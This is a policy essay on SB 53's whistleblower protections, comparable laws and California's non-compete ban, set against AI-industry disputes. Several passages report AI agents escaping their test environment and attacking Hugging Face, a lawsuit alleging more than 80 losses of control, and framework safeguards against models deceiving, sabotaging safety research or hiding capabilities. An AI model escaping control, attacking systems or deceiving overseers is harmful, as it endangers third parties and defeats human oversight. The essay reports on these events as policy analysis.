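The first public dispute over SB 53 began about five weeks after the act took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework, which classifies the risks of its models. The framework called for special safeguards to prevent models with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do.

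The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. It could infer a lot from public information: the framework's wording, the "high" rating, and the safety report OpenAI published with the model, in which it found no sign of the safeguards.

Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI said the framework required the safeguards only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The company did not claim that the safeguards were in place. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the point in the safety report. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and had relied on proxy tests, which measure something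 related, and on the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, read the documents and wrote, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

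An employee who worked on the release could have answered questions that the Midas Project could not: whether staff had always understood the rule to require both conditions or someone came up with that reading when the safeguards weren't ready, how close the model came to failing the proxy tests, and whether anyone on the Safety Advisory Group disagreed. The answers could matter in court, because another late amendment exempted false statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Internal messages from the week before the release would be excellent evidence of whether the company acted in good faith.

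A judge would have to decide what the framework's wording means in law, so no employee could have settled that question. The Midas Project spotted the discrepancy without any known inside help, which makes the case better evidence for publishing frameworks than for protecting whistleblowers. Still, it suggests that outsiders can make an allegation using public documents but may need more evidence to prove it.

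Ambiguous wording helps a whistleblower, because a company that calls its own rule ambiguous would struggle to argue that an employee was unreasonable to read it differently.

In May, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements. The company committed to assessing each new model for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assigning the model a tier from one to three for each risk. The Midas Project made further allegations in September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group found no tiers for three later releases, including GPT-6 Astra, and no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied, and said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

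An insider would be more useful here because the missing fact is simple. Somebody at OpenAI knows whether the company assigned the tiers and did not publish them or, considerably worse, never assigned them.

### The company writes its own rules

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that it is "totally up to" companies "to choose what the rules are". That is a serious problem for the supporters' argument, because a company can avoid violations by promising less. An early draft of the *California Report* seemed to suggest protecting reports of risk only if the company had violated its own policies. In April 2025, Bullock and Arnold warned that such a law would discourage companies from adopting strong policies.

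Under SB 53, covered employees can report a catastrophic risk whatever the company's safety framework contains. For everyone else, protection depends heavily on how much the company has promised. The company may also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes a justification for any material change.

Supporters can fairly reply that a company is embarrassed when it retreats from a safety commitment publicly, whereas it used to be able to retreat privately without consequence. But a numerical rule like xAI's is the easiest kind to enforce, so a cautious company lawyer would want to delete that kind first.

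### What the Attorney General can do with a report

The fourth step of the argument depends on the Attorney General, because only he may sue for SB 53's civil penalties. If his office does not understand a report or has other priorities, the step fails. When Nolan asked about GPT-5.3-Codex, the office would not say whether it was investigating.

To judge OpenAI's defence, the office would have to decide whether a proxy test measures autonomy, which is hard even for specialists. By February, Attorney General Rob Bonta was building an AI accountability programme (Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, still concluded in November that California would need to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI. One of Ziosi's twelve co-authors has since joined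 the state's Office of Emergency Services. Another has gone to Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has gone to OpenAI, which gives some idea of the competition for such people.

A good whistleblower reduces this problem because she can explain the test as well as hand over the results. But she may be mistaken or have a grudge, so the state needs someone else who can check her claims.

Her report also has to reach that person. Bullock and Arnold warned that, by default, nobody would be clearly responsible for processing such information, and that officials might ignore it. California law directs the Attorney General to refer whistleblower hotline calls to the appropriate government authority. It is hard to name such an authority when a model is dangerous but lawful. LawAI finds that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour, and that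 the Attorney General has "no clear mandate to intervene in the absence of a legal violation".

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for incident reports. So even if OpenAI had kept quiet, an employee who knew about the attack from the start could not have accused the company of breaking its duty to report incidents under SB 53. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law (Fortune, 2026).

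Bonta still opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the much older and broader laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies, and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

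If the courts accept this approach, LawAI's worry about the mandate becomes less serious, because the older laws can cover conduct that SB 53 doesn't. The older laws would also help whistleblowers, because an engineer who reported reckless testing under section 1102.5 could cite Bonta's complaint to show that her suspicion was reasonable.

The lawsuit also contains some of the best evidence that the state needs insiders. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Johnson (2026) sought OpenAI's comment for *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* but reported no reply. If the allegation is right, Bonta's subpoenas could not get him a full list of incidents that some of the company's engineers could probably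 have given him in an afternoon.

Financial penalties are a weaker form of pressure. A $1 million penalty is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer. The penalty section does not define how to count violations, so the total might be larger. If each missing tier in the September allegations counted separately, three models and four risks would make twelve violations, or at most $12 million. OpenAI could easily afford that, though it might care more about having to produce its internal messages in court.

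All of this works best after a company has broken a promise or done some harm. Suppose a safety evaluator tells the Attorney General that next week's release is dangerous, but the release would not violate SB 53. To stop it, the Attorney General would probably have to persuade a judge within a week that a model nobody outside the company has used already threatens a public nuisance.

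## The case that the protections are too narrow to rely on

Critics of SB 53 generally accept that it gives every employee more violations to report. They object that it protects too few of the people who warn about lawful dangers, and in a field this new, many dangers will be lawful. A safety evaluator who warns about next week's lawful release has legal protection if the company fires her for it, but most of her colleagues would have none for the same warning.

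Two of these critics had backed early drafts of the bill: The Signals Network, a nonprofit that represents technology whistleblowers, and Oakland Privacy, a transparency group. They criticised the final version to the San Francisco Public Press, which investigated how the whistleblower protections had shrunk.

### How the bill changed

The legislature amended SB 53 seven times between February and September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The table shows how the March draft, the July draft and the enacted text treat reports of a danger that involves no violation of law.

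| | March draft | July draft | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | All | All | Only those responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Contractors | Firms that work on the risk, and some of their managers | Individuals who work on the risk, including freelancers and agency staff | None |
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| How the harm happens | No limit | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
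| Cyberattacks | Any | The model carries out the attack or assists in it | The model acts with no meaningful human oversight |

Under the California Legislature's March text, any employee could report a danger, but contractors could do so only if they were involved in "assessing, managing, or addressing" such dangers. The final text leaves out contractors and covers only employees "responsible for" that work, which is probably a stricter test than being involved in it.

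A few changes helped whistleblowers. In July, a committee cut the casualty threshold from 100 to 50. The March draft banned only rules, regulations and policies that prevented reporting, but the enacted text also bans contracts that do. It lets covered employees report to their own managers, even if those managers have no authority to investigate.

The July draft had a separate rule for outside firms that assess catastrophic risk. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis that month, the rule would have barred developers from using contracts to stop these firms, or their employees, from going to the Attorney General. A developer could still have dropped a firm that did so, but the rule offered some protection, and the final bill omits it.

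The Public Press found that the definition of a protected whistleblower narrowed between 2 and 5 September. The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September by 59 votes to 7.

### Who asked for the changes

In April, SB 53 consisted of the whistleblower chapter and a plan for a public computing cluster, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee had received no timely opposition to it. By July the bill had grown, and the technology industry was objecting to much of it.

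A coalition of trade groups that included CalChamber wrote that the whistleblower chapter needed more protection against abuse. The Assembly Committee reproduced its two specific complaints. The coalition said that the bill's use of "employees" for contractors might later cause disputes about their status, and it suggested the term "covered person" for both groups. It also said that the words "scheme, or course of conduct" made the definition of catastrophic risk far too broad.

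Both features were gone by September. The coalition got what it wanted on the second. It got more than it had requested in writing on contractors, because the term "covered person" would have kept contractors protected.

Companies may have asked for more in private. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. Gandhi's colleague Adam Billen testified that the last amendments resulted from negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Wiener's staff acknowledged talks with TechNet, a trade group, and said Anthropic had given "technical assistance".

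None of this shows who proposed limiting the protection to covered employees. When the Public Press asked Wiener about the late amendments, he said he could not recall the details, and his office later said it could not answer. The Senate Rules Committee released letters to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff.

According to the Assembly Committee, CalChamber and two other trade groups still argued in September, after the concessions, that SB 53 rewrote whistleblower law for one industry when existing law was already robust. They wrongly claimed that the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report dangers to public health. The act's whistleblower section is about fraud, so it would seldom help a safety researcher.

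### The unclear boundary of "covered employee"

According to LawAI, one advantage of limiting protection to the people responsible for critical safety incidents is that they are likely to make better-informed reports. Gandhi defended the limit for a different reason, telling the Public Press that if too many people can claim protection, the number who might use it unfairly "goes really high".

His worry would be more persuasive if SB 53 protected leaks to the press or complaints without evidence. Extending its protection to every employee would probably give the Attorney General more reports to read, but it wouldn't let anyone publish a trade secret.

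The unclear boundary also deters people from reporting when the law may well protect them. An engineer who maintains the software that runs safety tests but doesn't interpret the results may or may not be "responsible for" assessing the risk. Unless her company notifies covered employees individually, she has to guess, and if she guesses wrong she could lose a job that may pay more than a million dollars a year. The July draft was much clearer because it would have protected her whatever her duties were.

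### Contractors

Developers often hire contractors for long engagements and important roles, according to LawAI. The Assembly Committee acknowledged that removing contractors from SB 53 left red-teamers and auditors unprotected. The Public Press compared the bill with federal whistleblower laws for the aviation, car and rail industries and found that those laws cover contractors as well as employees.

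CalChamber's coalition fairly objected to the word "employee", which brings in rules on overtime, payroll tax and much else. But the coalition also suggested "covered person", which would have solved that problem, so the objection is a poor reason for the result.

California's test for employment answers this objection better. The Labor Code generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can prove three things, including that the work falls outside its usual business. Testing models for dangers before release looks like part of an AI developer's usual business, so a red-teamer who works alone might well be legally an employee, whatever his contract calls him. But the test has exemptions, including some for professional services and for dealings between businesses. He might not find out whether he was an employee until a court decided, long after he had made his report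 and lost the work.

### Fifty casualties and a single incident

A covered employee may report a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, and a risk exists before anyone is hurt. The Public Press reported that employees are protected only if harm has already happened or they predict a catastrophe, and its comparison table mistakenly marks reports made before any harm as "not protected". Most kinds of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but that definition determines which employees are covered, not what they may report. Wiener was more accurate when he told the paper that protection would apply "before or after" harm.

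A whistleblower needs only reasonable cause, a standard that LawAI calls friendly to whistleblowers, so Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy overstated the burden in saying that one would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a safety problem would cause. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) makes a more careful version of the complaint. A reasonable belief is easy to define when the question is whether a company lied, but harder when the question is whether a risk is foreseeable, material and large enough, and company lawyers will contest each of those terms. LawAI worries that this will discourage people from reporting at all.

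The 50-person threshold matters little if a model can guide an amateur through making a contagious virus, because the toll could be far higher. The requirement that the harm come from a single incident is a bigger problem. Suppose a model helps four unconnected people make chemical weapons, and each kills 20 people. The total is 80, but no single incident passes 50. An employee who reported the model after the second attack would have to argue that the next one could be much worse. That is usually reasonable to believe about weapons, so she would have a decent case.

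An employee would have almost no case if the harm she reported was spread across many users. Gantt, a Harvard law student, gives the example of an employee who discloses that a model is causing emotional attachments and contributing to psychotic episodes. However many people are affected, there is no single incident, and the model has not helped with a weapon, committed a listed crime or escaped control. Wiener himself told the September hearing that models had tried to get children to kill themselves. He said this "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill", but it almost certainly doesn't.

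CalChamber's coalition defended a bright line, arguing that researchers often disagree about what counts as a risk. That is a good reason to exclude vague unease, but a weaker one to exclude a documented danger to a few dozen people. The 50-casualty threshold also isn't very clear in practice, because employees have to estimate the number in advance.

### Going public, and staying anonymous

LawAI objects that SB 53 doesn't protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent. Supporters can reply that a published warning may also tell criminals how to exploit the model, and that officials can act on a private warning. That reply depends on officials acting. If the Attorney General's office doesn't, the employee's only other protected outside channel is a federal authority, which may also have no power over a lawful release.

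Critics also say that the outside channels lack confidentiality. LawAI finds no requirement to keep reports to the Attorney General anonymous or confidential, and Luskin wants explicit guarantees of both. They are right that SB 53 adds little, but the Labor Code already provides some protection. As the Assembly Committee notes, it requires officials to keep the identity of a caller to the Attorney General's hotline confidential during the initial review of the call.

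After the initial review, the Attorney General must weigh the risks to trade secrets and security before sharing an employee's report with other parts of government, but the act doesn't require weighing the risk to the employee. The office would probably remove her name anyway, but she has to trust it to do so.

### The $10,000 penalty

LawAI calls the $10,000 penalty for retaliation meagre. A large developer that fails to publish its safety framework may owe up to $1 million, which suggests that legislators put little thought into the retaliation penalty.

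The $10,000 figure is fairly standard, however. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of its RAISE Act, a similar law on frontier AI, that set the same amount for whistleblower violations, even though other violations could cost up to $30 million. Legislators tend to expect the employee's own lawsuit to be the main deterrent.

That lawsuit is less certain for an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law. Luskin points out that SB 53 doesn't explicitly provide for back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages. An employee might recover them through a wrongful termination claim, if a court allows one. She also notes that SB 53 permits arbitration agreements, so a company may be able to move the dispute from open court to a private arbitrator. California probably could not have banned these agreements, because federal law generally overrides state bans on them.

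The low penalty is therefore the least important of these objections. Raising it to $1 million would help whistleblowers a little, but a clear right to damages would help them far more.

### What New York, the EU and Congress do differently

Other legislators have written broader rules, so California's limits are not technically necessary. The table also includes New York's general whistleblower statute, the EU Whistleblower Directive as it applies to breaches of the EU AI Act, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025.

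| | SB 53 | New York Labor Law § 740 | EU Directive with the AI Act | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protects contractors | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protects reports of a danger that breaks no law | Covered employees only | Yes | No | Yes |
| Minimum size of the danger | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion | None | None | None |

New York's Section 740 protects anyone who reasonably believes that an employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". According to LawAI, significant harm to one person can be enough. In the earlier example, a model can lawfully go on sale despite helping amateurs make a virus. The safety evaluator, the pre-training engineer and the self-employed red-teamer could all report it with protection in New York, but only the evaluator clearly could in California.

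New York's statute, Section 740, is worse for whistleblowers in one respect. A worker must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, although there are exceptions, including one for imminent and serious danger. A Californian can go to the Attorney General first. Section 740 doesn't protect a report to a newspaper either.

New York nearly adopted California's rules. Its governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed replacing the RAISE Act with language taken almost entirely from SB 53, according to reporting that the Public Press cites. In the final deal, New York wrote no special rule for AI whistleblowers and left them under section 740. As a result, they have broader protection than AI whistleblowers in California.

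The EU Directive covers self-employed workers, contractors' staff, shareholders, board members and volunteers, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. It protects reports of breaches of EU law, so in principle it does not cover reports of dangers that are lawful. The AI Act makes this less of a problem because it requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An employee who thinks her company is ignoring such a risk can often describe that as a breach.

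The Directive also protects a person who goes to the press if she has already reported to the authorities and they took no appropriate action in time, or if she has reasonable grounds to think there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. This is close to what the "right to warn" signatories asked for in 2024. It weakens the argument that a legislature must either ban leaks or allow all of them.

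Grassley's bill would protect the widest range of whistleblowers. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors, and Gantt notes that it isn't limited to AI labs. They could report violations of federal law, security flaws that might let someone steal a model, and a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. According to Luskin, the bill would also void arbitration agreements, which Congress can do and California probably can't. Gantt prefers it to SB 53 for these reasons, and the bill's text supports him. But it was still a proposal when he wrote, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

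### Proposals to change SB 53

Wiener said in November 2025 that he had no plans to update SB 53, and the legislature left its whistleblower chapter alone in 2026.

OpenAI made the year's most prominent proposal on 21 August, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wants SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defines a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

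None of these requests concerns whistleblowers directly, but granting them could help whistleblowers. If developers had to report an attack like the one in July, hiding it would violate SB 53, and section 1102.5 would protect any employee who told the Attorney General. If legislators also expanded the Labor Code's definition of a critical safety incident, the engineers who monitor models in training could more easily show that they are covered employees.

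By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. New definitions could bring more companies under the whistleblower chapter. But the department doesn't have to consider which of their workers the chapter protects, so a red-team contractor could remain unprotected even if the chapter covered every AI company in California.

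## The case that freedom to leave is the stronger lever

A researcher whom SB 53 leaves unprotected can still resign, and if she works in California she can join a rival lab immediately. People who doubt that reports to officials will change much tend to put more faith in that freedom. An AI company can tolerate an awkward letter from the Attorney General, but it would struggle to train its next model if the few dozen people who know how to do it left. If they are right, California's nineteenth-century rule against enforcing non-compete agreements may be the most useful thing the state does for AI safety.

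Companies behave as though they fear losing staff. In June 2025 Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million, which is ten thousand times the Labor Code's penalty for punishing a whistleblower. But companies make such offers to people who make models more capable, and it is much less clear that they would pay to keep a safety evaluator who repeatedly objects to releases.

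### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that someone unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Whistleblower law protects voice, and non-compete law helps determine how hard it is to leave.

Exit, or leaving, hurts an organisation, but managers learn little from it about the cause. A manager who loses five researchers in a month knows that something is wrong, but not whether they left over safety, pay or how they were managed. Employees who use voice, or complain, can explain the problem, but managers can ignore them. Hirschman thought that a complaint carries more weight when the person making it could plausibly leave. He also saw that easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to go, and they may not complain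 before they do.

A Californian researcher who objects to a release therefore has more leverage than one who would have to wait a year before joining a competitor. But this holds only if losing her would hurt the company and she says why she might leave.

### California's ban on non-competes

The California Business and Professions Code's *Section 16600* (2024) voids any contract that stops a person from practising a lawful profession, trade or business. The main exceptions concern the sale or break-up of a business, according to Crowell & Moring's *California Supreme Court Leaves Intact Broad Prohibitions On Enforceability Of Non-compete Agreements* (2008). An AI lab can therefore bind a founder to a non-compete when it buys her startup, but not an engineer it simply hires.

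Federal courts had nevertheless allowed some "narrow" restraints, according to *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP (2008) 44 Cal.4th 937*, a case summary by GMSR, a law firm that represented the employee. The Supreme Court of California's decision in that case put a stop to them. The employee, Raymond Edwards, was a tax manager in the Los Angeles office of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. When Andersen hired him in 1997, it made him promise that for 18 months after leaving he would not do the same kind of work for clients he had recently served. In 2002 the US government indicted Andersen in connection with its Enron investigation, and the firm began selling off its practices. HSBC, which was buying part of the tax business, offered Edwards a job.

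Andersen would release Edwards from the non-compete only if he signed a document giving up all claims against the firm and promising not to disparage it. He refused. Andersen fired him and withheld his severance pay, and HSBC withdrew its offer. The trial court thought the non-compete was narrow enough to be lawful because Edwards could still practise his profession. The California Supreme Court held that section 16600 has no exception for narrow agreements. It said the statute shows "a settled legislative policy in favor of open competition and employee mobility" (quoted in Kachmar 2008).

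The facts of the case also show how an employer can use a non-compete to get employees to stay silent. Andersen was about to stop practising accounting in the United States, so it had little to fear from competition. But the non-competes still restricted where its employees could work next, so it could offer to release them in exchange for a promise not to criticise it. An AI company in a state that enforces non-competes could offer the same trade to a researcher who wants to leave over safety concerns.

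California tightened the rule from 1 January 2024. Section 16600 now requires courts to void a non-compete in an employment contract "no matter how narrowly tailored", unless an exception applies. The new section 16600.1 makes it unlawful to include such a term in the contract, and it required employers to tell affected staff in writing by 14 February 2024, including many who had left, that their non-competes were void. Prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 for each violation, according to Vaquill (2026).

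The other addition, section 16600.5, comes from the California Legislature's *Contracts in restraint of trade* (2023). It makes a void non-compete unenforceable "regardless of where and when the contract was signed", although courts in other states may not agree. A worker can sue an employer that imposes or tries to enforce one, and the employer pays her lawyers' fees if she wins. Legislators acted because Californian employers were still asking staff to sign terms that no Californian court would uphold. An engineer may well obey such a term if she doesn't know it is void.

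### What an employer may still do

A company in California still has several ways to make leaving harder:

- It can hold a former employee to her confidentiality agreement, as long as the agreement isn't so broad that it keeps her out of her field.
- It can sue her, or her new employer, for taking trade secrets. Epstein Becker Green adds that a company can probably still stop her from using its secrets to win over its customers.
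- It can pay her in shares that vest in instalments, and keep whatever has not vested when she leaves.
- It can forbid her to work for a competitor while she is still on its payroll.

Since January 2026, section 16608 has restricted "stay-or-pay" terms, under which a worker who leaves early owes the employer money. It still allows some signing bonuses that an employee must partly repay if she quits within two years. It does not cause unvested shares to vest.

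### Gilson's argument about Silicon Valley

The best-known argument that this law matters comes from Gilson's *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999), which compares Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology district outside Boston that had fallen behind it. AnnaLee Saxenian had attributed the difference to culture, since Californian engineers moved between firms and took what they knew with them, while engineers in Massachusetts tended to build a career at one company. Gilson thought the cultures differed because Massachusetts enforced non-competes and California did not.

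His reasoning starts with tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing a job and cannot easily write down. This knowledge mostly moves between companies when people change jobs. All the companies in a district may gain if engineers circulate freely, but each would prefer to hire from its neighbours while keeping its own staff, so they are unlikely to agree to let staff move freely. Early Silicon Valley employers took legal action against people who left, and accepted job-hopping only after those efforts failed.

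Trade-secret law could have kept employees from moving to competitors, as a non-compete does, but Gilson found it a weak barrier. The employer has to separate its secrets from the employee's general skill, and the line between them is blurred. Litigation is slow and expensive, and it can reveal the secret it is meant to protect. A company that sues its former engineers may also find it harder to hire new ones. When Informix sued eleven programmers who had left for Oracle in 1997, Oracle ran advertisements that included the line "Advice to Informix: Hire programmers not lawyers". Gilson did think the law was effective when someone had copied documents or the secret was obvious.

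He worried that the doctrine of inevitable disclosure could be a way around the ban. It lets a judge keep someone out of a new job because she could not help using her old employer's secrets there. A California appeals court rejected the doctrine in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), so an AI company in the state can't use it to keep a researcher from joining a rival.

Some of the Valley's largest companies then tried secret agreements. In 2010 the US Justice Department accused Apple, Google, Intel, Adobe and others of agreeing not to recruit each other's employees. Those four later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by their staff. This is good evidence that employers feared employees leaving even when business was going well, although they feared having to raise pay rather than losing an argument about ethics.

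### Whether the law makes people move

Gilson's comparison cannot show that the law caused the difference, because California and Massachusetts differ in many other ways. Economists have tested the idea in several states.

Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006), in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, used a monthly government survey of households to compare how often college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers in the country's 20 largest metropolitan areas. Men in Silicon Valley did so roughly 40% more often than the sample average. Rates in other Californian computer clusters were similar, which suggests that the cause was statewide. But Californians outside the computer industry changed jobs no more often than people elsewhere, even though section 16600 covers them too. Fallick and his colleagues wrote that they had "no direct evidence" that the law was responsible and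 could not rule out local culture.

A better test comes from a state that changed its law for unrelated reasons, as Michigan did. It had banned non-competes since 1905. In 1985 it passed an antitrust reform that repealed the old statute, and lawmakers seem not to have noticed that this also ended the ban. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008) quote a Michigan lawyer who told them, "We backed our way into it." They also found more than twenty pages of legislative analysis that never gave non-competes as a reason for the bill.

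The study used patents to follow 98,468 inventors who had worked in Michigan or in other states that did not enforce non-competes, and counted a move when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different company. After Michigan began allowing enforcement, inventors there, excluding those at car companies, became 19.8% less likely to move than inventors in the comparison states. The gap arose because mobility rose in the other states and did not keep pace in Michigan, though it did not fall there. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the published version of the study put the effect at 15.4%.

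The effect was stronger for specialists. Marx and colleagues contrast a programmer who knows a common language, and can work in almost any industry, with a speech-recognition scientist, whose likely employers all compete with each other. Someone who trains frontier models is in much the same position as the scientist. According to *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016), technical workers in Michigan also became more likely to change industry after 1985, and those who did earned less. A safety researcher with a non-compete who quits might likewise have to work outside AI for a while.

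In July 2015, Hawaii banned non-competes in new contracts, but only at technology businesses. Balasubramanian and colleagues compared Hawaii's technology workers with workers in other Hawaiian industries and with technology workers in other states. Before the ban, about 9.1% of Hawaii's technology workers left their jobs each quarter. The ban raised that share by about one percentage point, or 11%, and raised new employees' pay by about 4%. The effect on departures was larger in the first year than afterwards. Departures include dismissals, so not all of the increase was people choosing to leave.

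Minnesota banned new non-competes in every industry in July 2023, and Narayan and Nunn (2025), in *The Early Labor Market Impacts of Minnesota's 2023 Non-Compete Enforcement Ban*, detected no effect on mobility or pay after about a year. This suggests not expecting too much from a ban, though they warn that it may be too early to tell, since older contracts stayed in force and the estimates are imprecise. The wider evidence still supports Gilson. Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz (2023), in *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility*, found that stricter enforcement of non-competes reduces pay and job mobility, most of all among workers who are likely to sign them.

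So the law probably makes technical workers modestly more mobile, perhaps by 10% to 20%. None of these economists measured whether people left because they objected to what their employer was doing, or whether the employer then behaved any differently. The only evidence on those questions is a handful of cases from the AI industry.

### Two departures and a threat at OpenAI

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in late 2020 with several colleagues, partly because they disagreed with the company about how to develop AI safely. They founded Anthropic in 2021. A year-long non-compete would have delayed them and might have persuaded some of them to stay.

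In September 2023 Anthropic published an early safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. This is probably the best case that leaving can improve safety, because people who lost an argument inside OpenAI built Anthropic and gave their old employer an example to match. Besides competition, AI companies also faced pressure from the British government, which had asked them to set out their safety policies before its international summit in November 2023.

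The same month, OpenAI's employees used the threat of leaving against its board. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Microsoft had said it would have jobs for all of them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

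No whistleblower report has led an AI company to act that fast. The staff's threat to leave was believable partly because they could lawfully have started at Microsoft immediately. In a state that enforces non-competes, the board could at least have threatened to sue, although Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and might have resolved the dispute another way.

But the employees used their power to restore a chief executive and did not ask for a change in safety policy. The board they defeated belonged to a nonprofit that was supposed to put humanity's interests ahead of investors'. Many employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion was in doubt while Altman was gone. The letter shows how powerful a united staff is, but it gives no reason to expect staff to unite over safety.

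Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI six months later, in May 2024, was a smaller departure but fits the safety argument better. Leike had led the company's work on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and he said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. He joined Anthropic within two weeks, which an enforceable non-compete would have prevented. OpenAI announced a new board safety committee the day Leike's move became public, and Altman was one of its first members. OpenAI also dissolved the team Leike had led with Ilya Sutskever, who left the same week as Leike.

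### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit Anthropic, wrote on X that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He had worked there for four months and gave up his equity, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly and said he was leaving the industry.

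Lawmakers reacted more broadly than they had to earlier warnings from staff at the two companies, according to Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026). Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Ted Lieu pressed for a mandatory "kill switch", and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI. Republican Senator Ted Cruz said he was working with Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar on a bill about catastrophic risks.

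Little of this quickly became law. The House had four working days left before the elections, and Solender reported that its Speaker, Mike Johnson, had given no sign of planning broad regulation. One senior Democrat said anonymously of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." Sanders and Casar introduced their bill later that month, but Congress has not passed it.

Coxon was due to testify at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October alongside representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), the Council's Speaker, Julie Menin, had proposed giving whistleblowers a share of any penalties resulting from their reports. They would not have to resign to receive it.

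Coxon's resignation is strong evidence that leaving can attract attention. Because he gave up equity, it was hard to dismiss him as talking up his employer's technology. But his resignation is weak evidence for the value of California's non-compete law, because he was not joining a competitor and could have quit just as freely in Texas.

The episode combined what Hirschman called exit and voice. Coxon left, and Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who both still worked at Anthropic, publicly backed the warning. Their support made it much harder to dismiss Coxon, who had been in the job only four months, as a lone malcontent.

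### xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI

Trade-secret suits are the most obvious way for an AI company to fight departures in California, and xAI has used them. In August 2025 it sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had admitted stealing secrets about its Grok models to take to OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, accusing the company of poaching staff and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code.

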